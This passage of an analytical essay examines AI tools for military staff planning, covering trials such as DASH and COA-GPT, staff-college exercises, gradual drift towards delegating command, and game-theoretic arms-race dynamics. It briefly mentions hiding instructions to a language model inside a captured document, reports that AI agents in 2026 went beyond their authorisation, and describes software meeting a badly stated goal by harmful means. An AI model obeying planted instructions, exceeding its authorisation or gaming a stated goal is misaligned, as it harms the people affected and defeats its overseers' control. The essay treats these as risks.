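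The number of options these tools produce is also a difficulty, because an officer has to work out which ones are invalid. Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 for each problem. Henley mentions a case in which 70% of a tool's recommendations were valid, and says one adjustment would have raised this above 90%. At 70%, 90 of every 300 options would be invalid.

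DASH-3, held that September, set harder problems. Crews from the United States, Canada and Britain had to handle tasks such as finding new bases for aircraft whose airfield had been damaged or protecting a disabled, drifting Navy vessel. Seven teams again supplied software. According to Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, people typically took about 19 minutes to produce a course of action, and 48% of their options were viable and tactically valid. The software took less than a minute, and the best tool reached 97%.

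The 97% score belongs to one tool out of seven, though much of the coverage has treated it as the score for AI in general. The Air Force both ran the programme and did the scoring. Its published account leaves out the other tools' scores, the number of options graded and whether the graders knew which options came from people.

Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the effort, was cautious about the headline figures. He told Breaking Defense that the organisers had deliberately put the crews under stress and outside their normal training (*Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*). Both sides got about 20 pages of documents, including tables of missiles and jammers, and an hour to solve the problems. People forgot or misremembered things, while the winning company had cleaned up every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance into a form its software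 could use.

That makes the comparison somewhat unfair, but the advantage is still real. Headquarters have to absorb unfamiliar data quickly, and software that applies all 20 pages will sometimes beat a tired officer who remembers 12. The trial had no second group of officers working from the cleaned-up data or with a good search tool, so we can't say how much of the gap came from better planning rather than easier access to the data.

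The simulation couldn't fully include weather, so the organisers announced closed airfields and delays manually. One of the errors in DASH-2 had involved sensors and weather, and it is unclear whether DASH-3 tested that weakness again.

Ohlund also said that none of the companies' tools was ready for operational use, and that generating options is only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for making an executable plan. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, described some of the output as "80% solutions" and a good foundation to build on. Such plans are useful first drafts, but they still need someone who can find what is wrong or missing.

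### COA-GPT and the Chinese trial

COA-GPT, a US Army Research Laboratory project, tries to come up with the options, a step that CADET left to people. The US Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026) outlines the process. Leaders enter their intentions into the system, partly by sketching on a shared map. The system uses the sketch to direct AI agents, and generative AI combines the mission with military doctrine and expertise to produce options, which the planners then compare.

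A planner at the port might circle the headland, mark the town as off limits and state the ten-day deadline. The language model would write out several options, each with its own units, tasks and timings. It might well suggest the landing from the sea that CADET couldn't have produced. But its reasons would be harder to check, because it has no list of rules like CADET's, which an engineer could search to find out why a fuel truck was put in the wrong place.

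The Army took COA-GPT to its largest experiment, in California, in July 2026. It hopes to cut planning from days or hours to seconds, but the announcement included no results. Amar Marathe, the project's manager, called communicating intent to machines a major scientific hurdle. The laboratory works on the map interface with Hyssos Tech, which sells Sketch-Thru-Plan, the surviving piece of Deep Green. COA-GPT therefore probably includes Sketch-Thru-Plan.

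In China's best-publicised trial, researchers at the National University of Defence Technology tested an AI "digital chief of staff" in a simulated beach landing. The Romanian news site Digi24, relaying the South China Morning Post, gives two versions of the result, one in which the system outperformed experienced commanders and decided 43% faster, and another in which it allowed the command team to act 43% faster than before.

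The second version is more plausible. The system mainly identifies critical information that a commander lacks. In the simulation, for example, it flagged that enemy reserves were unaccounted for and recommended sending scouts. The researchers also acknowledge a "cold start" problem, in which the system has nothing to work from because a commander has no recorded history of decisions. A system meant to replace the commander would hardly need that history. So the 43% probably compares a team using the software with a team working without it, and the five officers in the trial, who had an average of 12 years' service, were probably a benchmark for judging which information mattered. If so, the trial doesn't show that a machine commanded better than five officers.

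The system also recalled vital data with over 90% accuracy under electronic jamming. That is useful, but it measures memory, and a system could recall every report from the beach and still draw the wrong conclusion. Digi24 adds that the PLA has reportedly brought the system into battalion-level command, but this claim rests on the same second-hand account.

The article promoting Scale AI that Newsroom America relays also makes a similar claim about Thunderforge, that planning teams completed mission analysis 36% faster, with work at least as good as that of control groups. It credits "a leading defense research organization" without naming it. Until someone publishes the study, it is best to treat this as a supplier's claim.

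If the Chinese and Thunderforge figures are roughly right, software alone produced options hundreds of times faster than people did. In DASH-2, teams using software worked perhaps a third or two-fifths faster. The tasks differ, so the comparison is only suggestive, but one would expect such a gap if staffs spend most of their time reading, arguing and checking, which software speeds up much less.

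### What the staff colleges found

Staff colleges are good places to watch officers use these tools because their exercises last days or weeks and cover more of the planning process. But the evidence from these exercises is less rigorous, since instructors are teaching a course rather than running an experiment.

The US Marine Corps gave a few students at its Command and Staff College a language model during four planning exercises in 2024–25. Chapa and Cantu (2025), in *Human-Machine Planning*, report that the students used it most at the start, when they were analysing the mission and wanted plenty of ideas. They used it less when choosing a plan, partly because they preferred to talk to each other. The findings come from surveys and the supplier's usage data, which show what the students did and liked but give little evidence of whether their plans improved.

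Students were also more willing to use the model outside their own speciality. An artillery officer was much keener to use it when the exercise made him a logistics planner. Chapa and Cantu think this makes sense, because language models do better at general knowledge than at expert knowledge. But this pattern also means that officers relied on the model most where they were least able to spot its mistakes. An artillery officer who would notice an absurd firing range may accept an absurd estimate of how much fuel a brigade burns.

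In a two-week exercise at the US Army's Command and General Staff College, 61 students acted as the staff of a division, while a single medical service officer used a language model to do the work of the corps headquarters above them. The model wrote intelligence updates, damage reports and new problems for the students to solve. Small Wars Journal's *AI as a Higher Headquarters* (2026) reports that intelligence and executive summaries averaged 20 pages, whereas in earlier years they rarely exceeded 3. That is a strong result for training, where one officer had to keep a whole staff busy, but in a war the longer summaries might only mean more reading.

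By the third day, after the instructors had fed its summaries back into it, the model was projecting the enemy's movements five days ahead. But the model was also writing the reports on the enemy, so it was predicting events that it was helping to make up. A real enemy would have no reason to move as the model projected.

In a wargame at the US Army War College in July 2025, a team asked Donovan, a Scale AI product running the language model GPT-4o, for a plan. The plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) reports that the team built on it for about thirty minutes before noticing, and even then one member objected that "The machine said it was okay". This is only one anecdote about overtrust, but it shows that a model can write a convincing plan that can't be carried out, as when a plan needs more ships than the force has.

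Wilcox and Metcalf describe their evidence as anecdotal, and several generations of newer models have overtaken GPT-4o since its release in 2024. A newer model might detect the shortage, especially if it could check its plan against a list of available units. Their example still illustrates the risk of software that writes a plan without checking the arithmetic. CADET, despite its limits, calculated supplies and losses as it planned.

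### How far the results reach

A campaign is much larger than anything in these trials. One update of the US plan for war with Iraq took about 16 months, according to the U.S. Army's *All According to Plan*. Crews in DASH-3 had an hour. Presumably much of the 16 months was spent getting many headquarters to agree, and writing options faster would do little to shorten that process.

Small error rates also add up over a long plan. Suppose a campaign plan contains 50 decisions, each with a 97% chance of being sound, and any unsound one ruins the plan. If errors are independent and nobody corrects them, the plan has about a 22% chance of surviving (0.97⁵⁰). At 48%, the human score in DASH-3, it would almost never survive. Yet human staffs do run campaigns, so the calculation must be wrong somewhere, most likely in assuming that nobody corrects errors. When fuel doesn't arrive, for example, staffs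 notice and change the plan. Software's ability to detect and correct its own mistakes over several weeks may therefore matter more than the quality of its first plan, and the DASH results don't measure that ability.

A plan can pass every check for feasibility and still fail because the enemy expected it. CADET included enemy reactions, but they came from its own knowledge base. The published accounts of DASH describe problems to solve and mention no opposing team trying to defeat the solutions.

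Officers worried from the start that CADET would produce predictable plans. Rasch and colleagues found no sign of this, and argued that faster planning lets staffs explore more unusual options. They may be right, but a three-day trial with eight officers couldn't settle the question. Predictability becomes dangerous when an enemy sees many plans and learns the pattern. An enemy with access to the same language model might not need to see any. The defenders of the port could describe their headland to the model, use it to generate plans of attack, and lay their mines in the places that came up most often.

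Deception is a further problem because it lets the enemy choose what the sensors record. The defenders might park plywood launchers beside the coast road and keep the real ones in the ice plant. The drone pictures would be genuine, but the plan based on them would be wrong. Data can also be corrupted after the sensors have collected it. An intruder might change the load limit of the coast road bridge in a database, or hide instructions to a language model inside a captured document that the model will later summarise. Human staffs fall for decoys and bad records too, but a staff of hundreds includes people with different suspicions, whereas a hundred copies of one model are likely to make the same mistake.

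DASH-3 offers little reassurance that software won't invent answers in a war. Ohlund's team saw no invented answers, probably in part because the software had a fixed set of facts that humans had checked, which Breaking Defense notes is a well-known way to prevent them. In a war, nobody can check all the facts in advance, and the enemy will have supplied some of them.

Researchers have tested the loss of communications a little more. The Chinese system kept its memory under jamming, and CADET ran on a laptop with no network. So a planner can keep working when the link fails, but it can't receive reports that the minehunters have moved. A good human staff trusts a report less as it ages, and a good planning tool should widen its estimate of where the ships might be with every hour of silence. Recall of over 90% doesn't measure whether a system does this.

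Wilcox and Metcalf's most general objection is that language models can extend patterns from their training data but can't make the imaginative leap that an unprecedented situation requires. Their example is an exercise about a Chinese cyber-attack in which the students never considered Taiwan and the model didn't prompt them to. This is weak evidence for such a broad claim, because the students missed Taiwan too.

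By contrast, the best software in DASH-3 handled deliberately unfamiliar problems much better than the crews did. The two results are easier to reconcile if the exercises involved two kinds of novelty. DASH-3 combined familiar elements in new ways, and the briefing contained the facts needed to solve the problem. In the Taiwan exercise, the important fact was missing from the materials, and someone had to think of it unprompted. Software seems strong at the first kind, but there is too little evidence to judge how it handles the second. The Chinese researchers' system may struggle even with familiar elements, because they trained it for coastal areas and haven't tested it in cities or mountains.

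Finally, software may pursue a badly stated goal. A planner might enter the joint commander's task at the port as "one ship through the channel by day ten" and "no weapon lands inside the town boundary". The software could satisfy both by rushing a single freighter through a half-cleared channel and bombing the power station that supplies the town's hospital, which lies just outside the boundary. A human staff would probably realise that nobody wanted this, because they know what ports and towns are for. A language model may recognise the problem too, because it was trained on a great deal of text about both. But the more heavily a system optimises a score, the more any omissions from that score affect the outcome.

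The goal also includes limits on what the software may do. In 2026 leading AI companies disclosed several cases in which their agents went beyond what they were authorised to do while pursuing a task.

### What a fair test would need

The CADET team's blind grading is still a good starting point for a fair test of campaign planning. A modern version should compare experienced staffs working alone, software working alone, and staffs working with the software, all given the same information and the same time to plan. The results for staffs working with the software matter most for buying decisions, since armed forces say they will use the tools this way. The results for software alone matter to anyone who proposes to remove the staff.

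The organisers should then test the plans against an opponent. At the port, that would mean several simulated weeks against a skilled team that knows which software it faces and may use decoys, false documents and altered records. The organisers would cut the radio links without warning. On the eighth day, the government would change its mind about something important, perhaps by opening ceasefire talks that make an attack on the headland unwelcome.

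Independent judges should score each plan's outcome as well as how sensible it looked beforehand. They should publish the results for every tool, including the worst. They should also record how serious each failure was, because "not viable" can describe both a plan that wastes an afternoon and one that shells a fishing fleet.

The main practical difficulty is running enough games. By a standard statistical calculation, distinguishing a planner that wins 60% of its games from one that wins 50% takes nearly 400 games with each planner, while distinguishing 80% from 50% takes about 40. A staff college that runs a few two-week exercises a year can't come close to 400 and would need many years to reach 40. Rates of rare disasters are even harder to measure, because 100 games without a disaster would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

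Software can play against other software thousands of times, which solves the problem of having too few games. But the winner may have learned the quirks of the simulator, such as a road that never floods. Testers would therefore need to replay a sample of the games with people commanding the enemy side and check that the results hold. Armed forces could also begin more cheaply, by running planning software in the background of the large exercises they already hold. Nobody would act on its plans. The staff would seal them each evening and compare them afterwards with what the enemy team did.

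## What would an armed force gain by giving command work to machines?

Armed forces are buying command software without waiting for tests like these. They hope to decide faster, handle more sensors and weapons than a staff can follow, shrink headquarters that an enemy could bomb, keep cut-off units fighting, and make up for a shortage of trained officers. Each hope has some basis, but they justify different kinds of delegation, and several justify much less than automated command.

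### Speed

A staff's information gets older while it plans. If a missile launcher moves every half hour, a plan that takes 19 minutes to write leaves 11 minutes for the weapon to arrive. Dan Driscoll, the US Army secretary, says the side that senses, processes and strikes fastest wins, according to the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026). Some fighting does move that fast. Armada International, a defence magazine, cites anecdotal evidence that Russian forces can turn a located Ukrainian radio signal into an artillery aim point within minutes. The DASH trials showed that software can produce options that quickly. Driscoll's claim that the faster side wins is much harder to support, because faster work is usually somewhat less accurate.

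A hypothetical example shows how much accuracy is worth giving up for speed. A drone at the port sees the truck leave the ice plant, and someone must plan how to catch it. A good plan is worth 1 if it is ready at once, and its value halves every 10 minutes as the truck gets away. People take 19 minutes and are right 90% of the time, while a machine takes 1 minute and is right 60% of the time. The times are close to those in DASH-3, but the accuracy figures are invented and favour people to isolate the effect of speed.

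The expected value is the chance that the plan is good, multiplied by the value left when it is ready:

- People: 0.9 × 2^(−19/10) ≈ 0.24
- Machine: 0.6 × 2^(−1/10) ≈ 0.56

The machine does more than twice as well, even though four in ten of its plans are bad. But the calculation so far ignores the harm a bad plan does. If that harm is L on the same scale, people score 0.24 − 0.1L and the machine 0.56 − 0.4L, so the machine is better only while L is below about 1.06, where a bad plan does roughly as much harm as a perfect, instant plan would do good. Sending a drone up the wrong road does far less harm than that, and putting a missile into the fish market does far more. Once L passes about 2.4, even the human plan does more harm than good on average, and the staff should let the truck go.

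The result also depends on how quickly the plan goes stale. The table shows the values when bad plans cost nothing.

| A good plan's value halves every | People | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 0.24 | 0.56 |
| 31 minutes | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| 24 hours | 0.89 | 0.60 |

The choice between the coast road and a landing from the sea belongs in the bottom row, where saving 18 minutes brings almost no benefit.

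An officer could also check the machine's plan. Suppose this takes four minutes and raises accuracy to 80%. The plan is then ready after five minutes and scores about 0.57, slightly better than the machine alone, with half as many bad plans. Officers under pressure may not catch that many mistakes, but the example shows that a check can be worth the delay even when time is short.

Speed is therefore a good reason to delegate decisions that are out of date within minutes and do little harm when wrong, such as keeping a drone above the truck or sending a fuel convoy round a blocked junction, but a poor reason to delegate the choice of a campaign plan. Strikes near the town are a harder case because they are urgent and mistakes do serious harm. For these, the sums support using more accurate software, or rules that the commander sets beforehand, rather than removing the person.

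### More work than a staff can do

The second pressure is the number of choices a staff has to consider, which would be a problem even in a slow war. With 20 targets and 10 available weapons, there are 200 possible pairings. With 200 targets and 100 weapons there are 20,000, and each choice uses a weapon that might have been needed for another target. Defense One's *AI is about to reshape command structures* (2025) argues that headquarters have grown to handle air, space and information operations, and that adding officers now helps less and less because so many people have to coordinate with each other.

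The best evidence that software helps comes from the 18th Airborne Corps, where 20 people using Maven matched the output of a 2,000-person cell from the Iraq war. For *Building the Tech Coalition*, Probasco (2024) interviewed people who worked on the system and watched one of the corps' exercises, which begin with simulations and end with live fire at practice targets. The Iraq cell seems a demanding benchmark because, by her account, it specialised in targets that would soon move or disappear, and many regard it as the most efficient targeting cell the US military has had.

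Army leaders hope to reach 1,000 decisions an hour, counting both the targets officers choose and those they dismiss. If the same 20 people made all of them, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

A targeting cell has to identify targets correctly as well as quickly. Probasco describes soldiers who noticed that an algorithm was performing worse as the weather changed and worked with its developers to improve it. They could notice because they were still checking its results. Someone with 72 seconds for each target may not see that snow has changed what a launcher looks like. A longer target list also doesn't help a force that is short of aircraft or missiles, and such a shortage probably limited the strikes on Iran.

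This is still a strong argument for letting software sort reports, match weapons to targets and rule out hopeless pairings. These tasks make up most of the work by volume. Far fewer decisions need a commander, who may have more time for them once the sorting is delegated.

### Smaller headquarters

Between February and November 2022, Ukrainian forces struck Russian command posts at Chornobaivka, a village with an airfield outside Kherson. Beagle, Slider and Arrol (2023), in *The Graveyard of Command Posts*, count 22 successful attacks in eight months on the headquarters of two armies, a corps, a division and a regiment, along with their subordinate units. The attacks killed the general commanding one of the armies and nearly killed the commander of the other. Beagle and colleagues, all US Army officers, believe that the loss of effective command sapped Russian momentum west of the Dnieper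 and led to the eventual retreat.

Beagle and colleagues warn that American command posts would be easy for an enemy to find. A typical one is a cluster of tents with radio antennas and dozens of vehicles and generators. Staffs plan better when many specialists sit together, but a smaller group is more likely to survive. Software could ease that trade-off by doing routine work that now requires a person in the tent. Beagle and colleagues would like to fit a command post into three or four vehicles, with any post able to take over another's work.

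Jensen and Strohmeyer argue in *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* that smaller staffs supported by AI agents produce better options more quickly than large traditional staffs. They compared three designs for such staffs and judged one, which they call the Adaptive model, the most effective and resilient.

There is much stronger evidence that large headquarters attract missiles than that AI would save them. Lynch (2026), in *The Army Needs to Build Better Command Posts*, points out that in Ukraine even a single truck near the front is likely to be seen, and that attack drones can hit it while it moves. A headquarters of four vehicles may survive only minutes longer than one of forty. Lynch recommends hiding command posts in ordinary buildings or underground and linking them through commercial networks. Armies can do that without AI, though a smaller staff would be easier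 to hide.

Earlier technology also failed to shrink headquarters. Beagle and colleagues note that computers and better communications made staffs more productive, but commanders then wanted more information, which required more servers and more people. AI could easily have the same effect. A small command post that depends on a model in a distant data centre also has to keep transmitting, which may reveal its position to the enemy.

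### Units that are cut off

The Marine Corps is already testing agents for battalions that lose contact with higher command. Commanders often state an intent and leave subordinates to decide how to achieve it, a practice American forces call mission command and the French army calls command by intention. Delaporte (2026), in *Conversational AI as a Cognitive Accelerator*, argues that language models would strengthen this practice because units that understand their situation faster can do more on their own. The argument is sensible, but it rests on demonstrations and doctrine and lacks examples of isolated units that fought better with such a tool.

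Armies have long prepared for broken communications by training subordinates to act on the commander's intent without help. Wilcox and Metcalf regard the trust and shared understanding behind mission command as the US military's main strategic advantage, and they fear that reliance on AI agents would weaken it. A battalion commander who has always had a model to propose options might do worse than her predecessors when the computer running it breaks. But armies can use both approaches if officers still practise planning without the software.

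The risk of losing communications is a reason to move authority closer to the fighting. Automating the joint commander's headquarters would do little to help, because software there can't direct a battalion it can't reach. Where there are people, an army can give the authority to them. The case for giving it to software is strongest for groups of drones, which have no officer on board to take over.

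### Too few trained officers

Competent staffs take years to build. Lynch reports that most US commanders get few chances to train theirs for combat, because planning and personnel work at the home base takes nearly all of the staff's time. War makes the shortage of trained staff worse. Beagle and colleagues reported in 2023 that more than 1,500 Russian officers had been killed in Ukraine, including 152 colonels and lieutenant colonels, the ranks that typically fill the senior posts of a headquarters.

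Software can save staff a lot of time on some tasks. Captain Ryan Hetrick, who leads a Pentagon task force on generative AI, said in November 2026 that an agent built with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division had cut one cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15, MeriTalk reported. Another agent, for officials who handled security at the football World Cup, cut a reporting process from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. These are the developer's own figures for selected tasks, and they don't measure whether the results were as good.

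Fewer mistakes from fatigue are another plausible benefit. Someone who has been awake for 30 hours makes mistakes with fuel tables that software would not. But the same person may also have to check the software's work, and tired people probably find it harder to challenge a fluent, confidently worded plan. The benefit is surest if the software's work lets people sleep, and it disappears if the headquarters uses the saved hours to produce more plans.

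AI also does not remove the need for trained staff. Jensen and Strohmeyer want officers to verify what the agents recommend and to take control if the networks fail. Those are difficult jobs, and an army short of experienced planners will also be short of people who can do them.

### When the headquarters is not the slow part

All of these gains depend on the headquarters being the bottleneck. Suppose the joint commander at the port wants to land a company on the headland, and the helicopters need 40 minutes to load and fly. Cutting planning from 19 minutes to 1 shortens the operation from 59 minutes to 41, which could matter a great deal. If the commander instead sends a brigade up the coast road, and the brigade needs two days, saving the same 18 minutes shortens the operation by about 0.6%.

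A headquarters can also issue orders faster than its units can absorb them, so how often it can usefully change a plan depends on the slowest people who have to act on it. If a battalion needs an hour to brief its companies and the software changes the plan every ten minutes, most changes will arrive before the soldiers have heard the previous one.

Supplies limit how fast a force can fight in a longer war. Harper reported that Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, has questioned whether the Pentagon's supply chains could sustain the pace of the Iran campaign for months or years. Software can show that missiles are running out and can perhaps make the stock last longer, but it can't bring next year's deliveries forward to this month.

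Governments also slow operations down, often for good reasons. If ministers want a day to decide whether an attack on the headland would wreck ceasefire talks, the staff have a day to plan it, so there is no benefit in a machine planning it in one minute rather than the staff doing so in 19. Removing that delay would mean delegating a political decision, which none of the five military motives supports.

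### Money, suppliers and careers

The military case justifies using machines for a good deal of decision support and letting them make a limited set of decisions automatically. Institutions have their own reasons to go further or faster. One is fear of falling behind a rival, but some of the pressure would exist even without a rival.

Suppliers stand to earn large sums, which a company would work hard to win and keep. In July 2025 the US Army signed an agreement with Palantir, worth up to $10 billion, that merged 75 existing contracts, according to Tom's Hardware. The ceiling on a Pentagon contract with Scale AI has risen fivefold to $500 million, ExecutiveGov (2026) reported. *Army's new battlefield command system ready to scale* (Terrill, 2026) reports that Anduril built the prototype for Next Generation Command and Control for $99.6 million, and that the Army then asked for $904 million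 in research and development money for 2027. The government may spend less than these ceilings and requests. Most of the Pentagon's $13.4 billion budget line for AI and autonomy pays for unmanned vehicles, and only about $1.2 billion is for supporting software.

Suppliers also help to define the problem that their products solve. The Washington Times (2026) reported a warning from Tadross and Jonker of Scale AI, which sells planning agents, that the United States "may not even have two days" to plan in a war with China. The independence of Jensen and Strohmeyer's study is harder to judge. It came from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a respected Washington research institute, but the Pentagon's AI office, a buyer, helped to pay for it, and Strohmeyer works for Scale AI. The Defense One article that criticises large staffs came out of work with the same research group, so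 it shouldn't count as a second, independent opinion. These ties don't make the argument wrong, but they are a reason to want tests by people with no product to sell.

Pentagon leaders have tied success to the adoption of AI. The Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, promised in its January AI strategy to reward "AI-first re-conceptions of legacy approaches". Hegseth told Stanley's office to define measures of "deployment velocity" for its main AI projects and report on them at least monthly, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, announced in May that its AI users had grown from about 80,000 to 1.5 million in a year, according to Smith (2026) in *Pentagon AI User Base Hits 1.5M as Battlefield Integration Accelerates*.

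Speed of deployment and number of users are poor measures of whether anyone commands better, though they are easy to count. A project manager who delays a release to fix a dangerous fault looks worse on both. Probasco found a better measure in the early work on Maven, where General Michael Kurilla, then in charge of the 18th Airborne Corps, judged progress by how efficiently his people handled targets rather than by development milestones. A count of wrong targets is needed alongside that measure.

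The Pentagon's new test for officers seeking promotion to general or admiral has no rule that promotes them for using AI. From 2027, colonels and navy captains who want that promotion will sit a test of planning and decision-making, in some versions against an AI-powered opponent, according to Military Times' *Pentagon adds new ‘warfighter’ evaluation for officers seeking first star* (2026). It tests the officer's judgement, and the Pentagon hasn't decided how much it will count. The pressure to use AI probably comes more from routine reporting, because an officer whose superiors report adoption figures every month will want to have something to report.

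### Depending on one platform

Maven is convenient, but an army loses a fallback with each older system it switches off. Stanley estimates that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" of them (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). Targeting, logistics and situation reports may all go wrong together if Maven fails or an intruder alters its data.

Some units are giving up their old tools while the new ones are still in development. The Army's III Armored Corps is the first to replace an older network with the prototype of Next Generation Command and Control under a new fielding process (Lawrence, 2026, *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities*). Less than two months earlier, the general whose division had tested that prototype called it "functional but not optimized".

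The Army has tried to avoid relying on a single supplier. It divided $93.6 million among nine companies to write applications for the new network (Ceder, 2026, *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software*), and at least 21 companies contributed to Maven. Using several suppliers makes it easier to replace a poor application, but it helps less with the underlying layer that holds the data and connects the applications, because replacing that layer would disrupt everything built on it.

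Staff cuts would make an army even more dependent on its software. If 20 people using Maven can do the work of the old 2,000-person cell in Iraq, they could do only 1% of that work if they lost Maven and each became as productive as a member of the old cell. The army could not quickly hire another 1,980 people, because experienced planners take years to train and nobody would have been training them. Supporters of smaller headquarters want people to take over when networks fail, but that means paying more officers than a normal day requires and running exercises for them, and those extra officers would be an obvious target for budget cuts.

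### How delegation grows without a decision

In 2017 the Pentagon sent Maven's first algorithms to special operations troops in Somalia, who found the software useless and disconnected it, Lawfare recounts. A contractor helped them try again, and they gradually found that it could sometimes pick out people and vehicles. This is a reasonable way to come to trust a tool, because the troops decided whether to use it based on how well it worked.

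Maven later gained links to other military systems as well as more users. According to the writer Alex Hollings, whom Delaporte quotes, it first sent firing orders to a rocket launcher in a test in 2020. By 2023 it could pass fire missions to the Army's artillery software during operations run from Qatar, and in June 2025 it was linked to the software that plans Army aviation missions. People still approved the strikes, but each link removed a step at which someone had to retype an order and might have stopped to read it.

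The port example shows how this could continue. In the first week, software recommends routes for the fuel convoys, and a logistics officer checks each one. She changes two in a hundred, so her colonel tells her to approve them in batches. One night a batch waits three hours while she deals with an ammunition fire, and two minehunters run short of fuel. The colonel then has the software send routes automatically unless someone objects within ten minutes. A month later, headquarters needs an officer elsewhere and moves her, because she now only watches a screen and nothing has been going wrong. Each step had a good reason, and together they moved the software from "recommends" to "acts alone", at least for fuel.

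Units need fuel to move, so software that allocates fuel has some influence over the plan of attack. If it also schedules repairs and assigns drones, it may in effect determine which battalion is ready to go first, while the brigade commander believes that he chose it.

Annett and Giordano, in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, argue that the Pentagon's rapid adoption of AI already signifies a change in who has the authority to decide. Their claim goes further than the public evidence about any one system, but they are right to look for the change in routine adoption as well as in formal policy. The Pentagon designed the Agent Network and its other priority AI projects to bypass its usual bureaucratic cycles, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. Many of those cycles waste time, but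 in some of them an official also asks what a system may do without permission.

An army could slow this drift by requiring a named officer to approve each move up the ladder separately, and by setting a date on which each approval lapses. At the port, the colonel's ten-minute rule would expire after a month unless he renewed it. He would have to look at what the software had been doing, and the headquarters would have a reason to keep someone who could still plan a convoy by hand.

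## Why does rivalry push both sides the same way?

Officers on both sides of a rivalry may prefer that people command both armies. Each side may still automate, because its leaders fear being the only ones who wait for a person to decide. That fear also makes an expiry date on the colonel's ten-minute rule harder to defend, since the enemy may not have one.

### The fear of being slower

Scholars of international relations use the term "security dilemma" for a situation in which one state arms to make itself safer, which makes another state less safe, and the other responds in kind. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, applies the idea to the speed of decisions. He cites Robert Work, then the US deputy defence secretary, who asked in 2016 how the United States should respond if rivals handed decisions to machines that were faster than American officers, even if the machines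 decided badly.

Suppose the defenders at the port learn that the attackers let software redirect drones and artillery without human approval. They can't tell how good the software is, but they know their own officers take ten minutes to approve a move. So they let their software move the missile launchers by itself. The attackers see the launchers moving faster, which makes it harder for any attacking officer to argue for putting a person back in charge. Both sides now have less control over their forces, and neither has gained an advantage over the other.

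A state can benefit from making a rival less secure, since this may deter an attack. Scharre explains that the harm comes from the rival's response. He compares the problem to financial markets, where very fast automated trading contributed to sudden crashes. Regulators there introduced "circuit breakers" that halt trading, but no regulator can order two armies to pause.

Rivalry also gives leaders a reason to automate beyond speed, because automation may make their threats more credible. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), a study of language models in simulated nuclear crises, cites survey experiments suggesting that people find nuclear threats more credible when automated systems back them, because humans then have less control. The defenders at the port might announce that their missiles will launch automatically if a minehunter enters the channel. The attackers could no longer hope that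 an officer would lose his nerve, but the defenders would also find it harder to back down. The surveys show how people judge such threats, but not whether a real enemy would give way.

### Three games

Game theory helps show when this fear is enough to make both sides automate. In each of the three games below, two armies choose whether to keep human command or automate it, without knowing what the other will do. The numbers rank the outcomes for each army, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). A pair of choices is an equilibrium if neither army could do better by changing only its own choice.

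| Game | Both keep human command | One automates alone (automating army, other army) | Both automate | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3, 3 | 4, 1 | 2, 2 | both automate |
| Stag hunt | 4, 4 | 3, 1 | 2, 2 | both keep human command, or both automate |
| Backfire | 4, 4 | 2, 3 | 1, 1 | both keep human command |

In the prisoner's dilemma, an army whose rival keeps human command gets a payoff of 4 by automating and 3 by holding back. If the rival automates, it gets 2 by automating too and 1 by holding back. It therefore automates in either case. Both armies end up with 2, although both could have had 3 by keeping people in charge. A trustworthy rival doesn't solve the problem, because an army could still gain by automating against it.

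*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of scenarios for testing AI models, includes a rivalry over autonomous strike drones in which a defence minister's best outcome is to accelerate while the rival genuinely limits its drones. The scenario assumes that the drones would give the minister's side a decisive edge, but whether automated command would do the same is in doubt.

The stag hunt is named after a story in which two hunters can catch a deer together, or either can leave to catch a hare alone. Here each army does best by matching its rival. If the rival keeps human command, holding back scores 4 and automating scores 3. If the rival automates, automating scores 2 and holding back scores 1. Both matching outcomes are stable, so the result depends on whether the armies trust each other to hold back. If we treat the ranks as amounts, an army should keep human command when it thinks its rival is more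 likely than not to do the same. *GT-HarmBench* uses the stag hunt to model the adoption of safe practices.

In the backfire game, automated command harms the army that uses it. An army that automates earns 2 instead of 4 if its rival keeps human command, and 1 instead of 3 if its rival automates too, so neither army automates, even without a treaty. Each army would still prefer that its rival kept human command, perhaps because a neighbour's malfunctioning system is dangerous.

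### Reliability, and beliefs about it

These games could describe the same rivalry at different levels of reliability. Suppose both armies score 0 when people command both. An army scores 2 if it is the only fast side and −6 if it is the only slow one, because the harm from defeat is greater than the benefit of an advantage. Automated command also lowers its user's score through blunders, such as shelling the wrong hill or starting a fight that nobody wanted.

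| Expected cost of blunders | Automating against a human-led rival (holding back scores 0) | Automating against an automated rival (holding back scores −6) | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | −1 | automate either way |
| 4 | −2 | −4 | match the rival |
| 10 | −8 | −10 | keep human command either way |

When command software is unreliable, neither army wants to automate. As the software improves, the armies enter a stag hunt, in which each does best to hold back only if the other does, and then a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better to automate whatever the other does. During the stag hunt, an army needs more and more confidence in its rival's restraint to justify its own. If blunders reduce an army's payoff by 5, it should hold back when it thinks there is more than a 25% chance that its rival will. If they reduce it by 3, that chance must be more than 75%. Safer command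 software is good, but it makes restraint harder to maintain.

Armies decide whether to automate based on how reliable they believe the software is. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, writes that people often trust a new technology too much at first, then too little after disappointments, even as it improves. With experience, their expectations come to match its performance. If both armies put the loss from blunders at 1 when it is really 10, both automate and each loses 10. If they put it at 10 when it is really 1, both keep human command and score 0, slightly better than the −1 they would have scored with accurate beliefs. Horowitz similarly suggests that a little too much distrust of missile-warning software could promote stability.

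One overconfident army can also change what a well-informed rival should do. If the true loss from blunders is 4, the informed army should automate once its rival has, because −4 is better than −6. If the loss is 10, it should hold back and let the rival make mistakes.

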